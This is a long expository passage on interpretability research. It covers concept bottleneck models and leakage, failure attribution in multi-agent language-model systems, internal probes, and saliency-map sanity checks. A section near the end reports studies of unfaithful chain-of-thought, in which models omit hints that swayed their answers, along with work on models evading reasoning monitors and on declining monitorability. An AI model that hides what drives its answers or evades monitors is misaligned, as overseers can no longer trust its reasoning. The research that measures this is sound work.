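| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strongest penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
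| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Almudévar and colleagues don't regard the loss of accuracy as a bad result, because it means the answers depend less on unlisted information. On Shapes3D, the listed concepts evidently contain little information about the shape, which wasn't apparent from the ordinary model's perfect score. But the model that revealed this was only 30 per cent accurate, which is a serious drawback. On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by over three points and hardly reduced the leakage.

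Correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error of ordinary models. Models with a weak or medium penalty gained the most from corrections, especially when some concepts stayed uncorrected. On the animal photographs, where there was little leakage to begin with, all the methods responded almost identically to corrections.

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalise concept values for carrying any information about the photograph, even what the concepts need, and rely on the rest of the loss to preserve the useful part. In a jointly trained model, this raised accuracy on birds from 70.8 to 72.7 per cent, and on another image collection, aPY, from 79.7 to as much as 86.0. On AwA2, several versions became less accurate, one falling from 83.6 to 82.3 per cent, although the researchers write that their models "consistently outperform"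 the originals. They also report less leakage and more effective corrections.

A mild penalty can improve accuracy by discouraging the model from memorising details of the training photographs. Galliamov and colleagues' theory predicts a benefit only if the penalty is small enough. The weakest penalty that Almudévar and colleagues tried did not reduce accuracy on birds, which was 78.3 per cent. A penalty is likely to reduce accuracy when it removes information that the answer depends on but the concepts don't provide.

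### The case for letting information through

Lists of concepts usually leave out something important. If nobody labelled "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts will have trouble recognising reptiles. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is therefore necessary, and that designers should control it instead of trying to eliminate it.

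He trained models on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A strict model with separately trained stages identified 47.6 per cent of the birds. A hybrid model, which also passed 500 unlabelled values from g to f, identified 73.3 per cent. The hybrid model's answer can therefore depend on something the concepts don't show.

In a hybrid model, f may learn to rely on the unlabelled values and ignore the concepts, in which case correcting a concept does nothing. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga has f make a second prediction for each training example, with every concept replaced by its correct value, and adds the error of that prediction to the loss:

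loss = usual loss + λ · error(f(correct concepts, unlabelled values), y)

The first part of the loss still trains the model to work without corrections. The second part trains f to use the concept values, which people can correct, and to take from the unlabelled values only the information that the concepts lack.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means the model's extra values contain whatever the photograph reveals about the answer beyond the listed concepts. Localisation means a concept's contribution to the answer is in the part of the model that a correction changes. Under standard assumptions, the added loss produces sufficiency. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation follows because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a concept where it is supplied is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

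The experiments offer some support. With the added loss, corrections increased the accuracy of hybrid models that had barely responded to them before. The method also worked on an ordinary network whose loss contained no separate term for concept errors. During training, the correct concepts replaced the outputs of 22 chosen neurons, and those neurons came to match the concepts fairly well on their own. Their average score was 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

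The hybrid model gives its largest weights to much the same concepts as the strict one. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs that each model weighted most heavily for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.3 of the five with the strict model. Two strict models trained from different random starts shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the added loss shared only 2.0 with the strict model. But the hybrid also has many small weights on the 500 unlabelled values, and the accuracy figures show that together these affect its predictions. In at least a quarter of the photographs, the hybrid was right where the strict model was wrong, and a person reading the concepts may not be able to tell why.

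Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions either, so a user may as well have the accurate hybrid. But a strict model's answer, right or wrong, follows entirely from the values passed to f, while a hybrid's answer may depend little on its concepts, even when both are correct. He also points out that critics rarely define "interpretable" precisely enough to test whether leakage reduces it. That is a reasonable complaint, but corrections provide at least one definite test.

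### Correcting a few concepts out of many

A birdwatcher faced with 50 attributes will probably correct two or three. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that such a partial correction can do arbitrarily large harm even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. The two conditions concern what information the values contain, so f may still handle a new combination of values badly.

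Suppose an unlabelled value records whether a photograph is blurred. In blurred photographs, g always outputs "no stripes" for striped birds and "stripes" for speckled ones. If f learns from g's output, it learns that "no stripes, blurred" means the striped species and "stripes, blurred" means the speckled one. If a birdwatcher then corrects "no stripes" to "stripes" for a blurred photograph of a striped bird, f's answer changes from right to wrong.

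Training f on correct concepts as well would reduce the problem in this example, which has only one concept. But with 50 concepts, there are 2^50 (about a million billion) ways to choose which ones to correct. Espinosa Zarlenga's proposed training covers only the cases where all or none are corrected.

Verghese and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs with 80 different lists of 50 concepts. For each list, they trained three hybrid models and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average loss ever rose above its level before the first correction. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss by 0.0198 on average. Training with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss changed this to a slight decrease of 0.0019, but 91.2 per cent of the orders were still harmful.

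That percentage includes very small increases. The largest increase was 0.0054 on average, about a quarter of the harm that full correction did to the untreated models. The figures are also averages over many photographs, so they don't show how often a correction spoiled the answer for a particular bird.

The researchers then added a further term to the loss:

max(0, error after one more correction − error before it)

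The term is zero if the correction helps or makes no difference, and positive if it does harm. Training applies it to random partial corrections. With this term, the largest increase fell to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders to 51.4 per cent. All three versions were about 78 per cent accurate, so protecting against harmful corrections had little effect on accuracy. Harm was more common when the list of concepts left out more of what determined the species. Real users wouldn't choose concepts to correct at random, and Verghese and colleagues leave other ways of choosing concepts to future work.

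In the example of the blurred photograph, the correction changes the concept but leaves the unlabelled value as it was. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a model that adjusts both. It learns how the concepts and unlabelled values vary together, and a correction to one then shifts the others. With one concept and one unlabelled value, the expected shift is

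shift in unlabelled value = (covariance / variance of concept) × shift in concept

With a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, a correction that raises the concept's score by 4 raises the unlabelled value by 2. Marcou and colleagues tested the design with reduced lists of 22 bird concepts and 9 animal concepts. They report that it was more accurate than competing models and that corrections still worked.

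### Where the concepts come from

Somebody has to choose the concepts and label them in every training example. Labelling ten concepts takes about ten times as much work as labelling one, so there are few suitable datasets. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used the bird photographs.

A cheaper method is to have a language model list the concepts, or to have a vision-language model such as CLIP, which scores how well a phrase fits an image, label the images. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models built this way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. The method also works only for concepts that people can put into words and a general-purpose model can recognise, which excludes some specialised fields.

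To find out how the source of the concepts affects corrections, Skirzyński and colleagues created images of fictional robots and a known rule that sorts them into two types by their body parts. One list of concepts came from the rule itself. A "discovered" list contained what annotators would notice in a limited sample, which showed only six of the ten kinds of foot. CLIP labelled a third version, and a language model wrote a fourth. A network trained end to end reached 88 per cent accuracy. These are the results for a basic concept model when every correction was true:

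| List of concepts | No corrections | Up to one per robot | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Discovered | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Discovered, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% |

A single correction made the model more accurate than the end-to-end network when it used the right concepts. Even correcting every concept in the discovered list didn't do this, because four robots in ten had a kind of foot that no concept described. After all corrections, the model classified 77 per cent of these robots correctly, compared with 92 per cent of the others. Three other, more elaborate designs, which pass on information beyond the concepts, also failed to outperform the end-to-end network with this list.

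With the automated lists, correcting the concept predictions made the models much less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though rounding added no information about the concepts. The models had evidently been using the decimals that rounding removed, as in the example of the striped birds. This test is also useful for real systems because it requires correct final answers but not correct concept labels.

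The results also depended on who made the corrections. A simulated expert who judged each concept correctly 80 per cent of the time achieved 42 per cent of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought. A language model that was also right about 80 per cent of the time achieved only 11 per cent. Most of its mistakes concerned whether a robot had knees, the concept that needed correcting most often. With the concepts from the rule, accuracy was 88.6 per cent after the expert made at most one correction but only 86.0 per cent after the expert went through the whole list, probably because the expert had replaced some correct predictions with wrong ones.

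A change to f that seems sensible can also make corrections less useful. Because the model detected knees no better than chance, the researchers tried a version in which knees didn't affect the answer. This version was more accurate before corrections, but correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only one or two points instead of about eight, because correcting the model about knees no longer changed the answer.

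Robots are a simplified test, and Skirzyński and colleagues warn that accuracy may be lower on real data. On two real datasets, they saw the same loss of accuracy after corrections.

A second benchmark suits concept models better. The task is to check whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, and each of the 27 concepts represents whether a particular row, column or block contains every digit once. A board is valid exactly when all 27 concepts are true. The models had to be right on 99 per cent of the boards they answered and could pass the rest to a person. On clear images, an end-to-end network answered 2.6 per cent of the boards, while the basic concept model answered 79.8 per cent. Having a person check up to three concepts on each remaining board raised the concept model's figure to 84.0 per cent. Checking all 27 raised it only to 88.5 per cent and took more work than it saved.

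On blurrier images, each concept prediction was only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards the model could answer without help fell to 58.8 per cent. Small errors add up over 27 concepts. If each prediction has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about 24 per cent of boards contain at least one error. If the error rate is 3 per cent, about 56 per cent do.

### Concepts for language models

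Research on concept models has mostly used images. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers, and the main text dataset among them appears in four. It consists of restaurant reviews labelled with concepts such as the writer's opinion of the food.

People can also look for concepts inside a language model that has already been trained. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the language model's internal values down into features, many of which people can name. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the model's behaviour changes. Espinosa Zarlenga regards this as a form of benign leakage, because each concept has a known place in the model while everything else still passes through. Unlike the concepts in a bottleneck, these features are named only after training, and the model doesn't have to compute its answer from them.

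A closer equivalent is what Skirzyński and colleagues call a typed decision model. The developer writes questions with a fixed set of possible answers, a language model answers them, and a rule turns the answers into a decision. The researchers describe the whole system as a concept bottleneck model, with the questions as its concepts. Their example is deciding whether an AI agent may take its next action. In such a system, a rule might block a command if the answer to "Does it delete files?" is yes and the answer to "Did the user ask for this?" is no. A supervisor who sees that the user did ask can change the second answer, and the rule then allows the command.

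If a person writes the rule and nobody trains the language model on the final decisions, a private code like the one in the table of birds can't develop between the model and the rule. But the list of questions can still be incomplete. If it doesn't cover whether a command sends files to a stranger, correcting every answer won't stop such a command. The experiments with robots and Sudoku boards used images, so they don't show how well people can correct a language model's answers in practice.

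## Can the steps of a language-model system be followed?

In a typed decision model, a language model only answers questions from a fixed list. Most systems built from language models are less constrained and consist of agents. An agent is a language model with instructions for a particular job and usually some tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. A developer might combine an agent that plans the work, one that looks up facts and one that checks the result.

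A language-model system with several agents resembles a pipeline because it divides a task into parts, and the agents exchange intermediate results in ordinary language. The surrounding software can log every message. An engineer who gets a wrong answer can read the log from the start and look for the mistake.

But the order of the steps varies, whereas the mail sorter always runs its stages in the same order. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, describe an agent system as a loop. If h is the history of the run so far, each step consists of

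agent = g(h)

input = φ(h)

output = what the chosen agent returns for that input

The function g chooses which agent acts next, and φ assembles the text that this agent receives. The agent's output then joins the history, and the loop starts again. In Magentic-One, one of the systems studied, an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialised agents. In another, Captain-Agent, a controller assembles a new team for every task. Step 4 may be a web search in one run and a calculation in the next, so an engineer can't prepare a set of correct outputs for it.

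Agents also redo earlier work. A planner that receives a useless search result can request another search, so step 9 may correct a mistake made at step 2. The system may also repeat the same failed search until it runs out of steps.

Free text is also harder to check than the digit reader's output, which a program can compare with the correct postcode. A message such as "the figures look fine" has no correct value to compare it with, and it might mean that an agent compared both figures with their sources, or only that it repeated the arithmetic.

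### A wrong figure in seven steps

Suppose someone asks an agent system how many letters per resident a town's sorting office handled in 2025. The office handled 52 million letters and the town has 130,000 residents, so the right answer is 400.

| Step | Agent | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asked for both figures and for a check of each against its source |
| 2 | Searcher | Returned 65 million letters, which is the figure for 2019 |
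| 3 | Searcher | Returned 130,000 residents, which is correct |
| 4 | Calculator | Divided the figures and returned 500 |
| 5 | Checker | Repeated the division, approved it and didn't open the sources |
| 6 | Planner | Told the Writer to report the result |
| 7 | Writer | Answered that the office handled 500 letters per resident |

The wrong figure enters at step 2, but the user first sees its effect at step 7. The Calculator processed its input correctly, but the Checker should have caught the error.

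### Which step is responsible?

Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the search for the agent and step responsible for a failure. Several papers from 2026 define the responsible step, but their definitions lead to different answers for this transcript.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, look for the earliest step whose correction would reverse the failure. They imagine correcting the output of step i and letting the rest of the run unfold from there, much like oracle substitution in a single case. If D is the set of steps for which this leads to success, the responsible step is

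i* = the smallest i in D

If the figure at step 2 had been 52 million, the later agents would have arrived at 400. Correcting step 5 would have worked too, because a Checker that opened the sources would have noticed that the year was wrong. Both steps are therefore in D, and the definition selects step 2 because it comes first.

Chen and colleagues look instead for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

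t* = the smallest t such that every possible continuation after step t fails

They take the agents' roles into account. If a later agent has the job of catching an error, the system can still recover until that agent fails to catch it. In the transcript, this makes the Checker responsible, at step 5. Taken literally, the formula would select an even later step, since the Planner could in principle have ordered another search at step 6. The agents' roles rule out step 6 because nobody after the Checker had the job of looking at the sources.

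A third definition allows several answers. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) defines the result as a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and kinds of failure. Here the set would contain the Searcher with step 2, for returning a figure from the wrong year, and the Checker with step 5, for skipping the check. This is the fullest description of the three, but it doesn't tell the engineer which fault to repair first. In the experiments that locate steps, Jiang and colleagues predict only one agent and one step.

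The step an engineer blames affects what they repair. If they blame step 2, they will work on the search, perhaps by making the Searcher report the year with every figure. Blaming step 5 will lead them to work on the check instead, and a better check might also catch other agents' mistakes.

The definitions differ more when two errors occur together. Suppose the Searcher had also returned 100,000 residents at step 3, and the system had no Checker. The answer would be 650. Correcting only the letters would give 520, and correcting only the residents would give 500, so neither correction alone would produce the right answer, 400. These two errors are entangled, like the failures of the finder and the digit reader in the mail sorter. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. If failure is measured by distance from the right answer,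 they would choose step 3, although step 2 came earlier and was just as wrong.

All of these definitions also assume that a correction either rescues the run or doesn't. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same correction might lead to the right answer in seven reruns out of ten. Anyone using these definitions therefore has to decide how many successes count as a rescue.

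### The first benchmark

Most of this research uses the Who&When benchmark, which *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced. The benchmark contains 184 transcripts of failed runs, 126 from Captain-Agent's teams and 58 longer ones from Magentic-One. Experts marked the responsible agent and step in each transcript. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would reverse the failure.

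The benchmark measures agent accuracy, the share of transcripts in which a method identifies the right agent, and step accuracy, the share in which it identifies the exact step. A method that selects step 3 in the invented transcript would get the step wrong but the agent right, because the Searcher also acted at step 2.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of asking the language model GPT-4o to find the error. The model received the whole transcript at once, received it one step at a time until it picked a step, or repeatedly chose the half of the transcript it judged to contain the error. Showing the whole transcript was the most accurate way to identify the agent that made the error, at 53.5 per cent, while going step by step was the most accurate way to identify the step where it occurred, at 14.2 per cent.

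A step accuracy of 14.2 per cent is even less impressive than it seems, because many transcripts are short. According to Liao and colleagues, picking a step at random is right in 19.1 per cent of the Captain-Agent transcripts and 4.2 per cent of the Magentic-One transcripts. In their comparison, where no method received the correct answer to the task, all three ways of asking did worse than random choice on the Captain-Agent transcripts.

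### What a log of messages leaves out

Some of these errors come from the transcripts, not from the model reading them. Who&When records what the agents returned but not everything they received. In the invented transcript, the Planner asked for a check against the sources at step 1. If the software passed only the division to the Checker, then the Checker completed its task, and the fault lies in how the system assembled its input. A log of outputs looks the same whether or not the Checker received the Planner's full request.

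Chen and colleagues estimate that outputs alone aren't enough to attribute the failure reliably in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When cases. They built a benchmark with fuller records, TraceElephant. It contains 220 failed runs from Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single-agent programming system. For every step, it records the agent's complete input as well as its output and any tool use. It also describes how each system is built and includes the system itself, so that engineers can rerun parts of a failed task.

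They then hid some of this information from GPT-4o to measure how much it helped. In this test, a program based on GPT-4o could look up individual steps before deciding, and it had the correct answer to the task or, for programming tasks, the test results.

| Information available | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
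| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The full record raised step accuracy from 17 to 30 per cent. Chen and colleagues report this as a gain of 76 per cent over the lower figure. Agent accuracy rose less, probably because an agent's role is often clear from its messages. Even with the full record, the method identified the right step in 26 per cent of cases when it was not given the correct answer.

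Rerunning the system helped a little more, raising step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. The program picked up to three suspicious steps, changed the input at each one to steer the agent away from the supposed mistake, and checked the next three steps. It didn't continue to the end of the task, partly because many failures came from the system's design and a single correction might not have made the run succeed. The reruns therefore show only whether a correction improves the next few steps, which is weaker evidence than showing that it makes a failed run succeed.

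Early errors that became apparent only late in a run were especially hard to find. For Magentic-One, accuracy in identifying the responsible step was 8 per cent when that step was in the first third of the run and 52 per cent when it was in the last third. Most of Magentic-One's failures began early, often with a poor plan.

People don't always agree on the responsible step either. Three annotators with experience debugging such systems first labelled the runs independently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. They then settled the uncertain cases by discussion, so a method that disagrees with the final label may have picked a step that one of the annotators had originally chosen.

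### The best results of 2026

Methods for Who&When improved a good deal during 2026, even though its transcripts still lack the inputs. EMFA, by Liao and colleagues, starts from the step at which the failure becomes visible and works backwards. A language model marks which later steps used which earlier information, and labels each suspicious step as the source of an error, a carrier that passed it on, or a symptom. In the invented transcript, step 2 is the source, step 4 is a carrier and step 7 is the symptom. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same unsuccessful action. Without rerunning any steps, the model then picks, from at most four candidates, the one whose repair it rates as most likely to have made the run succeed.

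Newer language models also do much better than GPT-4o without any special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues simply asked several of these models to find the failing step. The table shows their results beside those that Liao and colleagues report, including results for CHIEF, the best earlier method.

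| Method | Magentic-One, agent | Magentic-One, step | Captain-Agent, agent | Captain-Agent, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole transcript shown to GPT-4o | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
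| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |

The methods in the first four rows didn't receive the correct answer to the task. Zheng and colleagues describe their task as finding the step from the transcript alone. Their percentages are consistent with a test on 28 Magentic-One and 63 Captain-Agent transcripts, about half the benchmark, so one transcript changes the Magentic-One figures by 3.6 points. Claude Opus 4.8's lead over EMFA on those transcripts could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that asking a 2026 model a simple question works about as well as an elaborate method built around GPT-4o, and that both miss the exact step in roughly half of the shorter transcripts and more than 60 per cent of the longer ones.

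Combining the two approaches doesn't necessarily help. When Liao and colleagues ran EMFA with three newer open models, all three had lower step accuracy than GPT-4o. The researchers don't explain why, but a procedure with many prompts may suit the model used to develop it.

ASCon, the method of Jiang and colleagues, is a small network that learns from labelled failures. It identified the right step in 63.3 per cent of test runs on TracerTraj, a separate collection with its own training examples, but in only 20.1 per cent on Who&When, where it received no further training. A network that has learned how errors look in one set of systems may therefore be of little use on its own in another. Its predictions were more useful when given to a large language model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the right step in 22.3 per cent of the Who&When transcripts without ASCon's predictions and in 43.5 per cent with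 them. This is close to EMFA's result, which works out at about 45 per cent over all 184 transcripts.

None of these figures can be compared directly with the 33 per cent on TraceElephant, because the transcripts, the amount of information and the definition of a correct answer all differ. For example, choosing step 5 in the invented transcript would be right under TraceElephant's rules but wrong under Who&When's.

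### Signals that the answers leave out

Zheng and colleagues also studied seven small open models, with half a billion to seven billion parameters, that were bad at naming the failing step. The researchers wanted to know whether the models lacked the necessary information or had it but failed to use it in their answers.

They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values. For each step of a transcript, they took the list of internal values x at the step's last word or word fragment, rescaled it and computed

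s = w · x + b

Training on labelled transcripts sets w and b so that failing steps get a high score s. On a new transcript, the probe picks the step with the highest score.

On the Captain-Agent transcripts, the probes found the right step in 37 to 48 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Asking the same models directly found it in only 11 to 24 per cent, even with the best way of asking. On the Magentic-One transcripts, the probes found it in 18 to 29 per cent of cases and direct questioning in 4 to 18 per cent. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

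The comparison doesn't fully support that name. The probe learned from transcripts with the failing step marked, while the models answered without such training, so part of the probe's advantage may come from learning what failing steps in this benchmark usually look like. Training a classifier of similar size on the text alone would help separate the two explanations. The researchers could also attach probes at two places in every layer of the model, and if they reported the place that did best on the test transcripts, the scores are somewhat too high.

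A second experiment supports their interpretation more directly. Language models contain attention heads, small parts that determine how much each word draws on the others. The researchers found some heads that tended to focus on the failing step and others that strongly influenced the answer. They used the first group's combined output to pick a step, then added a signal for that step to the second group. This raised step accuracy above that of the best direct prompt for all seven models on both kinds of transcript, in one case from 11 to 29 per cent. The method needs labels to select the first group, but not to analyse new transcripts. The result suggests that the models contained usable information that rarely reached their answers.

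Zheng and colleagues also argue that larger models aren't clearly better at this task. That holds among the seven small models, but not when they are compared with the large commercial models in the same table. On the Magentic-One transcripts, the commercial models had a step accuracy of 25 to 39 per cent, compared with 0 to 11 per cent for the small models.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, score steps without labels. They compare two versions of a model, one from before and one from after reinforcement learning, the phase of training that rewards successful behaviour. The score of an action is

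β · log(probability after / probability before)

where β is a positive constant. If training raised the probability of an action from 0.1 to 0.4, the logarithm is about 1.4, and if training lowered it from 0.4 to 0.1, it is about −1.4. A step with a low score is a likely mistake. On Who&When, they report a step accuracy close to that of a method trained for the task. Few companies publish both versions of a model, so outsiders can't apply this to most commercial systems.

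### Written reasoning inside one model

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The text often looks like a log of steps, with figures looked up, divided and checked, and a reader may take it for the output of a stage. But a language model that writes reasoning r about a question x computes

answer = m(x, r)

and can use the question directly, like a mail sorter whose last stage also receives the photograph. The reasoning works as an intermediate output only if something forces the answer to depend on it.

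Sometimes a task is so difficult that a model has to rely on its written reasoning. A model that can't multiply two long numbers in one step, for example, has to write down partial results and use them. For an easy question, the model may settle on an answer early and write reasoning that doesn't affect it. A researcher can test for this by changing a figure in the reasoning, such as 500 to 400, and letting the model continue. If the answer is still 500, the written figure probably didn't determine it, unless the model corrected the change.

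In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested the faithfulness of models' written reasoning. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and a faithful account would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025. Because a model can follow a hint without written working, the test shows that reasoning can omit an influence that the model doesn't need to write down.

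In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made the hints so complicated that a model had to work through them to use them. The hints then showed up in the model's reasoning.

Unprompted mistakes of this kind seem to be rarer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The researchers found such unfaithful patterns in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The test detects only contradictions, so it would miss a model that left the same influence out of its reasoning for both answers.

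A reader may not need a complete account of a system's steps to spot a problem. "Monitorability" is how well someone can predict a model's behaviour, especially misbehaviour, from what it writes. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), OpenAI found that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning generally helped. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had decreased. Probes by Zheng and colleagues (2026) point to a related limit, which is that a model can contain information about a failure that its answer doesn't reveal. Zheng's team examined answers and internal values but didn't test whether written reasoning was faithful.

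Developers can make the answer depend on the written figures by splitting the work between two calls to a model. The first call writes down the figures it has found, and the second receives only those figures and an instruction to divide them. Changing 65 million to 52 million then changes the answer from 500 to 400. If the first call can write freely, its text can still pass on more than the figures, much as the decimals did in concept models. A form with fixed fields for the number, the year and the source limits this extra information. A program can also check these fields, and in the invented transcript the year 2019 would have stood out at step 2.

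## Can an end-to-end network be explained afterwards instead?

Readable stages require people to decide in advance which concepts or objects matter, and often to label them. The alternative is to train the most capable network possible on final answers alone and explain it afterwards. The network can then use evidence that nobody thought to name. Explaining afterwards also works on networks already in use. Whether it can replace readable stages depends on how well the explanations show why an answer was wrong.

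### Heatmaps and shares of a score

A network that classifies photographs gives each class a score. A gradient heatmap, the simplest kind of saliency map, shows how sensitive one of those scores is to each pixel. If S is the score and xi is the brightness of pixel i, the map's value at that pixel is

Ei = ∂S/∂xi

The calculation resembles the one used in training, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the slopes show how the score would change if the photograph's pixels changed. A large value for a pixel means that changing it slightly would change the score a lot.

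Several other heatmaps build on this one. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the photograph. Grad-CAM uses the slopes at the last convolutional layer, where each value covers a whole region, so its maps are coarse. Guided backpropagation discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, which produces cleaner pictures. Integrated gradients start from a neutral input b, such as a black image, and average the slope along the straight path from b to x:

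IGi = (xi − bi) · average of ∂S/∂xi along the path

For the function x² at x = 3, with the baseline b = 0, the gradient is 6. The average slope from 0 to 3 is 3, so the integrated gradient is 3 × 3 = 9, which is the whole difference between the function's values at 3 and at 0.

SHAP, a widely used feature-attribution method, also divides up a difference. It estimates Shapley values, the rule that earlier shared out a joint gain between the finder and the digit reader, but with features of the input in place of stages. Suppose a network that routes letters used only two features. Let d be 1 if the postcode starts with a 3 and 0 otherwise, and let g be the greyness of the envelope, from 0 to 1:

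score for Bern = 4d + 2g − 1

If d averages 0.5 over all letters and g averages 0.1, the average score is 1.2. The formula is additive, so the order of the features doesn't affect their shares, which are 4(d − 0.5) and 2(g − 0.1).

| Letter with postcode 3001 | Score | Gradient for d and g | Shares of d and g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey envelope | 5 | 4 and 2 | +2.0 and +1.8 |
| White envelope | 3 | 4 and 2 | +2.0 and −0.2 |

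The gradient is the same for both letters because it measures how the score would change if each feature changed. The shares measure how far each feature moved a letter's score from the average, and they add up to that letter's total difference from the average (3.8 for the grey envelope and 1.8 for the white one). Real networks aren't additive, and the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, so SHAP estimates the shares from a sample of altered inputs.

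Methods like SHAP and LIME probe a network only by changing its input and recording its output. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) point out in *Aligned explanations in neural networks* that this is unreliable when features are correlated. If every letter to Bern came in a grey envelope and every other letter in a white one, the formulas 4d + 2g, 6d and 6g (d for a letter to Bern, g for a grey envelope) would all give the same scores. Only unusual letters, such as a grey one to Zürich, could show which formula the network uses, and testing enough of them can take a lot of computation.

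A faithful heatmap can still narrow the search for an error. For the letter to Bern that went to Zürich, it could show whether the network had relied on the sender's address or the recipient's. But if the map highlighted the recipient's postcode, the engineer still wouldn't know that the network had taken the 3 for an 8. In the pipeline, the engineer could see that mistake in the recognized digits.

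### The sanity checks of 2018

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and redrew the heatmap each time. If the map hardly changes while the network loses everything it has learned, the map can't be explaining what it learned. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. They compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

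The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines and requires no training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. On a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative values changed almost immediately. The method multiplies the gradients by the input, so the bird's shape remains visible even if the gradients are meaningless.

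Adebayo and colleagues later corrected one claim about guided backpropagation. Its maps do not depend on the weights of the higher layers, but they do change somewhat when the lower layers are randomized.

Other researchers questioned the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that a method may seem to fail because of the chosen task. For example, if a photograph contains a single object on an empty background, even a random network may produce a map that outlines it. A revised test uses images that combine several objects, so a trained network's map should differ visibly from a random one's. Guided backpropagation passes this version, according to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) accepts that a good map should depend on the weights, but argues that methods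 can fail the 2018 test for other reasons.

Researchers still use the test in 2026, with mixed results. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that detects crop diseases, using 40 images of apple plants. The table gives the correlation between the original map and the new one, so a value near 1 means the map hardly changed.

| Layers made random | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
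| Final classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

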